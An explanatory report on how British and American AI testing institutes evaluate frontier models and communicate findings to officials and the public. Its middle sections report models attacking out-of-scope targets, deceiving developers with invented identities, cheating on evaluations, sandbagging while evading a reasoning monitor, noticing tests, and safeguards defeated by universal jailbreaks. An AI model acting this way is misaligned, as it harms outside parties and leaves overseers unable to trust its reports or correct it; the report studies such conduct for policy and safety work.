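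Two rates can still differ when their intervals overlap, so comparing them directly is better. Fisher's exact test assumes that the two versions are equally good and that chance alone divided the 9 successes between them. There are 184,756 ways to pick which 10 of the 20 runs belonged to the earlier version. In 68,332 of them, the successes split at least as unevenly as 6 to 3. The ratio of these counts is the *p*-value, about 0.37, which means that two equally good versions would produce a gap at least this large more than one time in three.

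The runs alone therefore do not establish that the newer version is better or that the two are equal. If the true rates were 30 and 60 per cent, AISI would have needed between 40 and 50 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, provides a little more evidence. It simulates an attack on the systems that run industrial equipment. The earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and failed to complete the range. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer version is probably the better attacker, but the evidence doesn't justify telling a minister that it is twice as good.

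For some decisions, the width of the interval matters less than it seems, because an attacker may need only one success. Even if the earlier version's true success rate was 11 per cent, ten attempts would produce at least one success about two times in three. This assumes that the attacker can keep trying, as a model can on AISI's range. In a company, an alert security team might stop the attacker after the first failed attempt.

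### The rate of improvement

Officials also want to know how soon models will be able to do much more. AISI estimates this using time horizons, where a model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete 80 per cent of the time. AISI assigns each of its narrow cyber tasks the time a human expert would need, then calculates a model's time horizon from its success rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best models at each date.

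In November 2025 AISI put the horizon's doubling time at eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The revision raises the horizon's growth over a year from about 2.8-fold to about 5.9-fold. When AISI left out any one model, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either trend predicted, and AISI said it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend.

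The estimate has some outside support. METR, a research non-profit, measures time horizons on software engineering tasks, and AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results. Software engineering is a related but broader skill, and METR tested a slightly different set of models.

The measurement is weakest for the newest models, which can complete the longest tasks. AISI timed human experts on somewhat more than a third of its tasks and used experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer, and few experts had been timed on those. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. When a model passes every task, the test can give only a minimum for its time horizon.

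AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, compared with up to 100 million on the ranges, because without the limit success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. Recent models gain the most from more tokens, so the limit probably holds them back more than it did earlier models and makes progress look slower than it is. AISI reported separately, in the summer of 2026, that raising such limits changes how fast the frontier appears to move. An official can safely conclude that this ability has been doubling in months, but the trend does not show when models will be able to break into any particular kind of organisation.

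### A harder target

By spring 2026 the ranges had become so easy that they no longer separated the best models. AISI spent five months on a harder one, Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI did not deliberately build in a route through it. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would get in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

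GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports how many runs each model had and notes that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut one of GPT-6 Astra's runs short. The last column of the table shows the Wilson interval for each count.

| Model | Range | Completed attacks | 95% interval |
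|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (AISI, April 2026) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version (AISI, May 2026) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| GPT-5.5 (AISI, May 2026) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version (AISI, May 2026) | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-6 Astra (Mathur, December 2026) | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
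| GPT-6.2 Astra (Mathur, December 2026) | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

Chance is no longer a likely explanation for results like the last two, but it is still unclear how well the simulated network represents a real one. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, so they started further inside than AISI had intended. Help Net Security lists other differences. A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off, the software lacked the latest security updates, and no person or AI system was watching for intruders. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which is unusual today.

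Some of these differences made the attack easier than it would be in a real company, but others may have made it harder. Real networks accumulate old, forgotten systems, and the NCSC noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

The absence of defenders is probably the most important gap. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, found that the model's average success on long attack scenarios was 59 per cent, up from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score on the company's separate evasion tests was essentially unchanged, at 52 per cent. A model can therefore become much better at breaking in without becoming better at avoiding detection.

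Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves. That judgement goes beyond what AISI measured. It also draws on the NCSC's knowledge of how companies run their networks, which testing a model could not have provided.

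In July 2026 AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model reaches the goal through a shortcut that the testers left open by accident, its score overstates the skill they meant to measure. Someone therefore has to read the record of what the model did, even when it succeeds.

### Safeguards

In a safeguard test, the red team attacks the version of the model that customers will get, and records whether the attack works and how long it takes. The team most wants to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around the model's safety rules rather than a trick that works for one question.

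AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Every system whose safeguards it tested could still be bypassed in some way. Its red team needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one model generation and several hours in a later one, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Protection still differed widely between systems, as Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* also reported.

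Manufacturers rate safes by how many minutes they withstand an expert with tools, and an official can read AISI's hours in much the same way, as an indication of how much effort an attack takes. An amateur will presumably need longer than AISI's specialists and may give up. A hostile government can spend months on the problem, so a delay of several hours would hardly hinder it.

The 40-fold increase is also better evidence about the best-protected models than about the danger to the public, because anyone who wants forbidden help can look for the system with the weakest filters. Attacks can also become easier again. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Safeguards that once took experts several hours to defeat by hand may take much less time to defeat automatically.

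The results of a safeguard test also depend on when the testers stop. In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user. It found two new flaws that could have let a skilled attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. After further analysis, it found a way past those protections that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

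Safeguard results also go out of date quickly because developers fix the weaknesses that testers find. A particular way of getting past the safeguards may no longer work by the time a minister reads about it, though she can still use a trend over several generations of models.

### Alignment

One example can show that a model has a capability or that its safeguards can fail, but an alignment test has to estimate how often unwanted behavior occurs when nobody prompts it. The testers must therefore choose situations that resemble real use, and the model must behave as it would if they were real.

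AISI's best-known result of this kind concerns GPT-6 Astra. The test was prompted by recent cases in which models had attacked real software projects, as Mythos 5 did during AISI's own testing that summer. AISI gave the model a difficult hacking exercise at which earlier attempts had failed, in an environment where internet access seemed to be on by accident. The improper way to proceed was a supply-chain attack, which hides malicious code in software that others rely on. The model could not reach any real systems, because other language models simulated the internet and wrote the responses to everything it did.

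GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the exercise in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. AISI published these figures on 28 September 2026, as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews. AISI tested the model before its public release and without the classifiers that normally block such activity.

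Help Net Security does not give the number of runs behind these percentages. If AISI ran both OpenAI models equally often, it needed at least 48 runs of each to get 29.2 and 6.3 per cent, which would mean 14 attacks for one model and 3 for the other. Even with that few runs, Fisher's test gives a *p* of about 0.006, so the difference between the models is unlikely to be due to chance.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, gives run counts for the same kind of test. When the instructions left unclear whether internet access was allowed, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. When AISI made the ban on internet access more explicit, it misbehaved in 2 of 500 runs. The Wilson intervals, about 9 to 15 per cent and 0.1 to 1.4 per cent, do not overlap, so the clearer instruction reduced misbehaviour. The 12 per cent and the later 29.2 per cent are too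 far apart to describe the same runs counted in the same way, and neither publication explains the difference.

Another problem is that these calculations treat every run as independent. Five hundred runs of a few similar scenarios are less informative than one run each of five hundred different scenarios, because a quirk in one scenario can affect every run of it.

It is unclear how much of this behaviour was defiance. Astra often asked the user for permission and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The instructions were arguably vague, but such a reply doesn't authorise an attack, and 2 of the 500 runs went wrong even after AISI had stated the limits more clearly. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked permission, yet attacked less often.

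### When the model suspects a test

AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation of its result. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it rightly believes that nobody can get hurt, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world.

That is only partly reassuring, because models don't reliably judge what is real. In earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting out of bounds. A model that is willing to attack targets it thinks are fake can do real damage when it is mistaken. AISI was still running follow-up experiments on this when OpenAI published the card.

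Suspicion of being tested can also make a model look better than it is. Apollo Research, a private evaluator that tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found references to being evaluated in the model's reasoning in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high setting of reasoning effort and 50.6 per cent at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

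Testers detect this kind of awareness mostly by reading a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. AISI found that this evidence is becoming less reliable. Astra followed instructions about the form of its written reasoning in 93 per cent of samples, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On mathematics problems solved with no written working, AISI measured a time horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol, though it warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. A model like this could notice a test without showing it in its chain of thought. OpenAI stressed that AISI had not tested whether Astra actually evades monitoring.

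### Good behaviour in a sample

AISI also looked for signs that Astra would sabotage AI safety research when placed in a simulated AI company, and found none. This is welcome, but a model that does nothing wrong in 500 runs could still have a true misbehaviour rate as high as 0.6 per cent, by the same 95 per cent standard. A popular model may meet a situation a million times, and at that rate it would misbehave 6,000 times. More runs without misbehaviour would lower this upper limit, but only for situations like those in the test.

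The results depend heavily on the situation being tested. In one of OpenAI's own tests, models worked on extremely difficult hacking exercises and could cheat by attacking a nearby system that was out of bounds. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system 55.4 per cent of the time at its highest reasoning effort, while Astra never did. In AISI's simulation, however, Astra attacked several times as often as Sol.

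Both results can be correct. The tests used different forbidden targets, and a model that behaves well towards one may not behave well towards another. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to match its own test, although its training does penalise cheating in general. Whatever the reason, an official who asks whether the new model behaves better than the old one will get an answer that depends on the test.

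OpenAI also produced the closest thing to an estimate for ordinary use. It replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and had an automated monitor grade how Astra and Sol handled them. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, or 0.063 and 0.135 per cent. These rates are far below those AISI found because most of the tasks offered no particular incentive to misbehave. But OpenAI chose the tasks and supplied the monitor, and it cautioned that the results are a poor direct measure of safety when outside customers use the models.

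AISI's figure of 29.2 per cent shows that Astra, without the classifiers and monitoring used in deployment, will sometimes pursue a goal by deceiving and attacking outsiders in a simulation. It does not predict how often the model attacks people in deployment, where those safeguards are present and few customers set it a nearly impossible hacking exercise. The result is a good reason to keep the safeguards in place and to write clear limits into an agent's instructions, without relying on the instructions alone.

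### What testing before release misses

Lack of time limits all three kinds of test. Apollo had three days with Astra, and had fast access to a version whose reasoning it could read for only two of them. AISI said limited testing time had reduced the depth of its work on whether people can monitor the model. It could not complete the tests in which Astra acts as an agent, which most resemble how customers will use it. Money is a smaller obstacle, at least for some tests. A typical successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168, so 50 such runs would cost less than $10,000.

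Time also limits elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. Poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless, and the effect can be large. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge in OpenAI's card, Astra scored 63 per cent, below the experts' 80 per cent, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90 per cent, so the true figure lies somewhere between 63 and 90 per cent.

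A model might also underperform on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it sandbags unprompted. But a low score from a model that can hide deliberate errors is weaker evidence than it used to be, though a high score is as reliable as before.

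Other gaps would remain even with unlimited time. A test result applies only to the version tested. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed a range that the earlier one could not, although Anthropic had not released a new model in between. On Zero Energy, AISI measured what the models did alone, not how much they could help a human attacker. AISI built its supply-chain test from past incidents, and it described searching for failures unseen in earlier models as an urgent and open problem.

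Institutes also differ in how they test, which makes their results hard to compare. AISI alone has used limits of 2.5 million, 50 million and 100 million tokens for different cyber tests. If one country's institute allowed a model 2.5 million tokens and another allowed 100 million, they could report very different abilities without either making a mistake. AISI and CAISI avoided this problem for the Chinese model Kimi K3 by testing it jointly in July 2026. The Network met in Seoul that same month and was still working on open questions in AI measurement. Until its members agree on more of the method, an official who receives two countries' results for one model will need to check which version each institute tested, with which safeguards and what token limit, before concluding that the institutes disagree.

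## How results reach ministers, officials and the public

For its first two years, until December 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) shared its results mainly "within government channels and with AI companies", as it wrote around the time of its first overview for general readers. AISI and CAISI each report through several channels, and the channel largely determines who learns of a finding, how soon and in how much detail.

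### The channels

Private feedback to the developer is the quickest way to report results. Testers can tell a company about a flaw on the day they find it, and can include the exact steps for reproducing it, which would be unsuitable for publication. When CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, it worked through them with OpenAI, and the public read about them in the company's account. The British government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes AISI's contact with companies as "day-to-day engagement".

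Some of these findings later appear in the developer's system card, usually on the day of release. Customers, researchers and journalists read the cards, but the developer decides what goes in, and neither institute can make a company publish a finding. OpenAI chose to include the number of runs behind AISI's results in its card for GPT-6 Astra, which helped readers judge those results.

The cards can also mislead readers about who did the work. Transformer noted in July 2026 that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none from CAISI, and took this as a sign that AISI was better at the job. This is weak evidence, because CAISI may have reported its findings privately or the companies may have left them out.

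Institutes describe their tests in their own words in technical posts and papers, mostly for specialists. The joint British and American assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release, and the institutes updated it on 12 August. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the number of attempts, the token limit and the reasons for doubt. One reason is that Kimi K3's overall score rests on a single set of 41 tasks and is less certain than the other models' scores. An official without technical staff would struggle with parts of the assessment, such as a chart on which a difference of 400 points means a tenfold change in the odds of solving a task.

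The AI Security Institute (AISI) often publishes posts like this. In five days in late April 2026, it published one on models that flatter their users, one on whether models would sabotage safety research, and one on how a model's surroundings affect its behaviour.

Summary reports take longer to produce and cover more. The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes its own, the Frontier AI Trends Report. AISI says it also coordinated the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which was chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published on 17 May 2024. The interim report, the forerunner of the International AI Safety Report, reviews research across the field, including the points on which experts disagree, so it is not mainly an outlet for AISI's test results.

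Ministers and senior officials usually get a briefing, which can come very quickly and address the decision they are facing. Transformer reported that when the White House was deciding how to respond to Mythos, Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, was briefed on what the model could do and held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. In Britain, the AISI directors' letter of 29 November 2026 went directly to the prime minister.

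Classified work reaches the fewest people. In the United States, some of it goes through CAISI's TRAINS Taskforce of government experts. The Department of Commerce has also told CAISI to develop tests with the energy and homeland security departments. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies work closely with AISI, according to the factsheet. Outsiders know that this work takes place, but not what the findings are or how long they take to arrive.

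### The Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI published the report on 18 December 2025. It draws on tests of more than 30 systems since November 2023 and focuses on language models released between 2022 and October 2025. The tests included automatically graded questions, tasks on simulated networks, attacks on safeguards, and studies in which novices did laboratory work with a model's help. Each model usually attempted each task ten times. AISI also surveyed British adults about their use of AI and searched more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests for signs that models had deliberately underperformed.

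AISI did not name models or companies when it presented its own results. Many of the charts show a line that steps upward whenever a model beats the previous best, so readers can see how far the frontier has moved but not whose model moved it. Where AISI had to compare two systems, it called them Model A and Model B. It said it wanted to show trends, not rank developers.

Models improved rapidly on the headline measures. Their success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 per cent in late 2023 to about 50 per cent. On software tasks that take a person at least an hour, it rose from under 5 per cent to over 40 per cent. On tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers, the best score was under 5 per cent in early 2023, but two models had scored over 60 per cent by the summer of 2025.

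Some of these numbers are easy to misread. The report says today's models are up to 90 per cent better than human experts at solving problems in laboratory experiments. The experts scored 44 per cent, so a model that is 90 per cent better scores about 84 per cent. A hurried reader could think the model scored 90 per cent or beat the experts by 90 percentage points.

### From the report to the press

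The government issued a press release and the factsheet on the same day. The factsheet covers the purpose of the report and what the government is doing about the risks, but it contains no test results, so journalists had to take their figures from the press release or the full report.

News stories about the UK AISI's findings differed a good deal. *Computer Weekly* followed the press release closely. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* led with biology and chemistry. El.kz's *One in three using AI for emotional support and conversation, UK says* (2025) relays a BBC story that led with the use of AI for emotional support, which was not among the press release's headline findings. eWEEK reported the same survey result under the headline *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* (2025).

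| Finding | AISI's report | Government press release | Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort to break safeguards | 10 minutes for one model and over 7 hours for another released six months later, for biological misuse | From minutes to several hours "between model generations", a "roughly 40-fold improvement" | "Across multiple model generations" (Computer Weekly) |
| Systems broken | A universal jailbreak for every system tested | Every system vulnerable to "some form of bypass" | "Some sort of bypass" (Computer Weekly) |
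| Hardest cyber tasks completed | Typically need more than 10 years' experience | Need "up to 10 years" | "Up to 10 years" (Computer Weekly) |
| Length of cyber tasks | Doubles about every eight months, as an upper bound | Doubles roughly every eight months | Appears to double every eight months (Computer Weekly) |
| Unprompted behaviour | No evidence yet of models spontaneously underperforming or copying themselves | No model "showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour" | The same claim (Computer Weekly) |
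| Novices writing virus-recovery protocols | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol (interval 2.8 to 7.9) | No figure | "Almost five times more likely" (Transformer) |
| Emotional use | 33 per cent in the past year, 4 per cent daily | Not among the headline findings | "Now use AI for therapy" (eWEEK) |

The changes in the press release mostly make the news more reassuring. The 40-fold figure compares two models on one of the best-defended subjects, and AISI found it much easier to break safeguards on many other subjects. "Some form of bypass" describes something weaker than a universal jailbreak, which got answers about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. "Up to 10 years" understates what the model did, because it turns a minimum into a maximum.

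The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology changed AISI's findings on behaviour the most, saying in general terms that no model had shown harmful behaviour. AISI had looked for two specific behaviours, deliberate underperformance and self-copying, and had not seen a model do either of its own accord. It added that models might be underperforming in ways its monitors could not detect, and that a few had noticed they were being tested and acted differently. Taken literally, the department's statement is hard to reconcile with the report, since AISI had got harmful answers from every system whose safeguards it tested.

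Haste or a wish for simpler wording could explain all of this. The "up to 10 years" looks like a slip. The press release also included unwelcome news, such as models helping non-experts do laboratory work they could not do before. It kept the most important caveat, that the results came from controlled tests and were neither a forecast nor an assessment of the risks in real use.

The summary at the front of the report had already left out some qualifications. For example, it doesn't mention that the chapter on AI agents calls eight months an upper bound, which means that the true doubling time could be shorter. This omission mattered because two months later AISI revised its estimate to 4.7 months, using a stricter standard of success.

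Transformer's "almost five times more likely" errs in the other direction. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a share *p* of the people using only the internet wrote a feasible protocol, and the odds for those using a model were 4.7 times as high, the share who succeeded with a model would be

4.7*p* / (1 + 3.7*p*).

If 20 per cent of people succeed without a model, multiplying the odds of success by 4.7 raises the share to 54 per cent, which is 2.7 times as many people. If 50 per cent succeed without one, the share rises to 82 per cent, or about 1.6 times as many. Only when success without a model is rare does 4.7 times the odds mean nearly 4.7 times as many people. At 1 per cent, for example, the share rises about 4.5 times. AISI gives no success rates alongside the 4.7, so a reader cannot make the conversion. The finding is still serious, but a minister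 who repeated "five times more likely" in parliament could greatly overstate the effect.

The survey result changed the most. Respondents had told AISI that they had used AI at least once in the past year for companionship, emotional support or social interaction. A single chat out of loneliness would count, though few people would call that therapy.

### Who controls the text

A developer decides what its system card finally says, but it is less clear how much influence developers have over what the institutes publish. NIST's May 2026 announcement of CAISI's agreements does not mention any right to review drafts. A company would have good reasons to want one, since a draft might reveal a trade secret or describe a flaw that its engineers have not yet fixed. But a company with the right to correct errors might also use it to bargain over the conclusions.

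Anthropic and AISI jointly published an unflattering review of Mythos 5, which suggests that a company's involvement in writing a review doesn't necessarily soften it.

Government has a say in how results are presented because it owns the institutes. AISI belongs to the department that issued the press release, which includes a minister's praise for the institute. The Trends Report itself shows little sign of political editing. It reports a universal jailbreak for every system tested, which a press office looking for good news would probably have left out.

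AISI leaves out some details because they would help attackers. The Trends Report omits the methods behind its highest-risk tests and does not name three of its laboratory tasks. When a New York Times reporter watched AISI's red team get anthrax instructions from a chatbot, the newspaper also agreed, for safety reasons, not to name the system, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

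The case for hiding models' names is more mixed. Naming the model whose safeguards were broken in ten minutes would have shown attackers which one to target. But the attack used a publicly known weakness, so withholding the name offered little protection, and it also spared the company embarrassment. The AI Security Institute has said that developers keep working with it because its evaluations are rigorous and reproducible. Presumably it also helps that the institute does not publish a ranking of their safeguards. But anonymity keeps useful information from buyers, such as a hospital that wants to know whether a chatbot it is considering is Model A.

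The AI Security Institute names models in its technical posts. In July 2026 it reported on the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and it has also named models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Whether it names a model seems to depend more on the kind of publication than on any fixed rule of secrecy.

### The halt to CAISI's publications

CAISI also used to publish assessments of named models. After Kimi K2 Thinking was released in November 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found it to be the most capable Chinese model at the time, though behind the leading American ones. The evaluation covered cyber skills, software engineering, science and mathematics.

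In May 2026 the administration began to restrict what the center made public. The page announcing the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI went up on 5 May and disappeared later that month. Its link returned an error message and then led to CAISI's general website, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*. Reuters asked the Commerce Department and the White House why, and neither responded immediately.

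In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while the government put a new executive order into effect, according to unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal (carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). They also said that White House officials had the May announcement removed because the executive order was not yet finished. The administration has confirmed neither explanation. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were working together on the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

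The order, which Trump had signed on 2 June, directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, described these terms in a letter to Cairncross and another White House official (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He pointed out that businesses had been able to avoid unsafe Chinese models because CAISI had published the security flaws it found in DeepSeek's.

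The order is a plausible reason for a pause, because if two parts of government are about to measure the same abilities, one should probably not publish results that the other wants to classify. It is a weaker reason for pausing work with no obvious connection to cyber attacks. Some officials told the Journal that they saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over testing.

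The halt was not complete. About six weeks into it, NIST's website carried an assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, that CAISI had produced jointly with the British. The written findings present the leading American models as averages, without naming them.

The assessment of Kimi K3 was also narrower than that of Kimi K2 Thinking, since it covered only cyber abilities. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained to the commerce secretary on 13 August that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration had told it in the AI Action Plan to do so "as appropriate". NIST attributed the small number of cyber tests to the way Kimi K3 was hosted, which doesn't obviously explain the lack of questions about Chinese politics. Khanna also asked the department to justify the missing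 web page and the blocked reports by 1 September. The secretary does not appear to have answered in public.

The evidence for the halt is good, though it comes mostly from unnamed people. The letters from Congress add little to it, because Budd relied on "reports" and Khanna cited the Journal and Transformer. The Associated Press also reported the halt in November, and the White House did not respond to its specific questions about the center, according to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

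The center has only partly resumed publishing. On 24 November it issued draft guidance on how to run tests, but by the end of that month there was no sign that it was again publishing assessments of named American models.

### Private briefings and public reports

There are good arguments for reporting results to officials privately. A tester can name the model, describe the flaw and admit how unsure she is without worrying about attackers, the company's share price or press coverage. She can also report immediately, whereas AISI's fullest account of two years of testing appeared two months after the last models it covered. CAISI kept testing models and working with other agencies after the halt, so officials may have lost very little.

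Private reports can also get expert scrutiny. Members of the TRAINS Taskforce know a great deal about weapons and cyber attacks and can read details that no institute would publish. But they all work for the same government, so they would be in a poor position to object publicly if an administration wanted a result to sound milder or more alarming. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that decisions of this importance should be "explained and rationalized in the public eye".

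Publication also lets people who were not briefed use the findings and quote them publicly, which they could not do with a classified report. Three weeks after the Kimi K3 assessment came out, Khanna quoted it in his public letter and asked what the department would do about the model's weak safeguards.

The Trends Report gives another reason to publish. Anyone can see that the press release changed "more than 10 years" to "up to 10 years", because both documents are public. Officials also summarise private briefings for other officials, who summarise them for ministers, and there is no reason to think they make fewer mistakes than a press office. Very few people can catch those mistakes when the original is secret.

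An institute can give its findings to the developer first and publish them later. OpenAI had AISI's first results on GPT-6 Astra in time to publish them on 3 September 2026, and could act on them before the release. AISI published its own account of the model's simulated attacks on 28 September, so everybody else could then examine the findings. CAISI could do the same if the White House allowed it to publish, with a longer delay for anything that would help an attacker.

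## Why the institutes are believed, and the grounds for doubt

A minister can't check AISI's test results herself, so she has to judge them by what she can see of the institute: who works there, whether other testers use its methods, who pays for it and how it behaves after a mistake. AISI does fairly well on all of these, but each also gives some reason for doubt, and in July 2026 the institute made a serious mistake.

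### Staff

AISI's reputation depends above all on its researchers. By February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit, it had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford and hired 23 researchers. People who have built frontier models know where they tend to fail, and company engineers are probably more willing to take criticism from former colleagues. The American center has recruited similar people. In July 2026 its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work, and Transformer wrote that many people considered the center's technical talent among the strongest in Washington.

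British law normally requires the civil service to hire on merit through a fair and open competition, which suits few researchers who already have offers from AI companies. AISI took this problem to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, in 2024, according to the commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission allows time-limited exceptions, and its *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* gives AI as its example of a field in which the civil service "simply struggles to recruit". The commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025), which lists people whom departments appointed by exception, includes AISI's heads of testing and alignment.

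Hiring this way helps AISI compete with companies for staff, but outsiders lose the assurance of an open competition. The commission partly makes up for this by requiring departments to report each appointee and by publishing the list every six months, except for names that a department has withheld for confidentiality.

Senior technical staff at AISI generally earned £105,000 to £145,000 in 2025, according to its job advertisement *Research Director*. In June 2026 AISI advertised the director's post at £100,000 to £162,500, so the head of the institute could earn less than a senior researcher. Someone who turns down several times as much to accept such a salary presumably cares about the work, which makes the staff easier to trust. But the pay gap also means that a tester can earn several times as much by moving to a company whose model she has just tested.

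The 2025 advertisement asked for a commitment of at least 12 months, so a researcher could examine a company's safeguards one spring and work for the company the next. A researcher who hopes for a job offer may give the company the benefit of the doubt without noticing. No case of this at AISI seems to be publicly known, but outsiders would be unlikely to hear of one. Past employment also causes trouble. In April 2026 the White House removed the new head of CAISI, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, partly out of hostility towards Anthropic.

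### The case of Matt Clifford

Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic shows how British officials handle such conflicts. Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. He held no post at AISI. The science minister set out the sequence of events in a letter to parliament (McDonald, 2026).

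Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that Clifford intended to join Anthropic. In August they agreed that he could stay at ARIA if he kept out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not use ARIA's information to the company's advantage. The public learned of his new job on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, the science committee's chair, called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest" in a House of Commons letter and described his new role as global lobbying. Clifford resigned on 6 September but agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor.

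Officials had privately considered the arrangement adequate, but four days after it became public, the department's interim permanent secretary, its most senior official, agreed further conditions for the remaining two months. Clifford had to keep out of any decision on the wider AI sector that might disproportionately benefit Anthropic. ARIA could not agree any partnership with the company and had to report to the department every fortnight.

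AISI's staff are civil servants, so the code for board members that officials applied to Clifford would not cover them. But stepping aside would be even less practical at AISI. Because ARIA funds many kinds of research, it can manage without its chair when a decision involves Anthropic. An AISI director who had to avoid every decision affecting one of the largest developers could hardly do the job.

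### Open methods and secret tests

AISI gives away much of the software it uses for testing. In April 2024 it released Inspect, a framework for evaluating language models. A tester supplies the tasks, decides which tools the model may use and chooses how to score its answers, sometimes by having another model grade them. A researcher who doubts a score on a published test can download the same software and run the test again. AISI added dozens of ready-made evaluations in November 2024, and in June 2026 it released more of the research software behind its tests.

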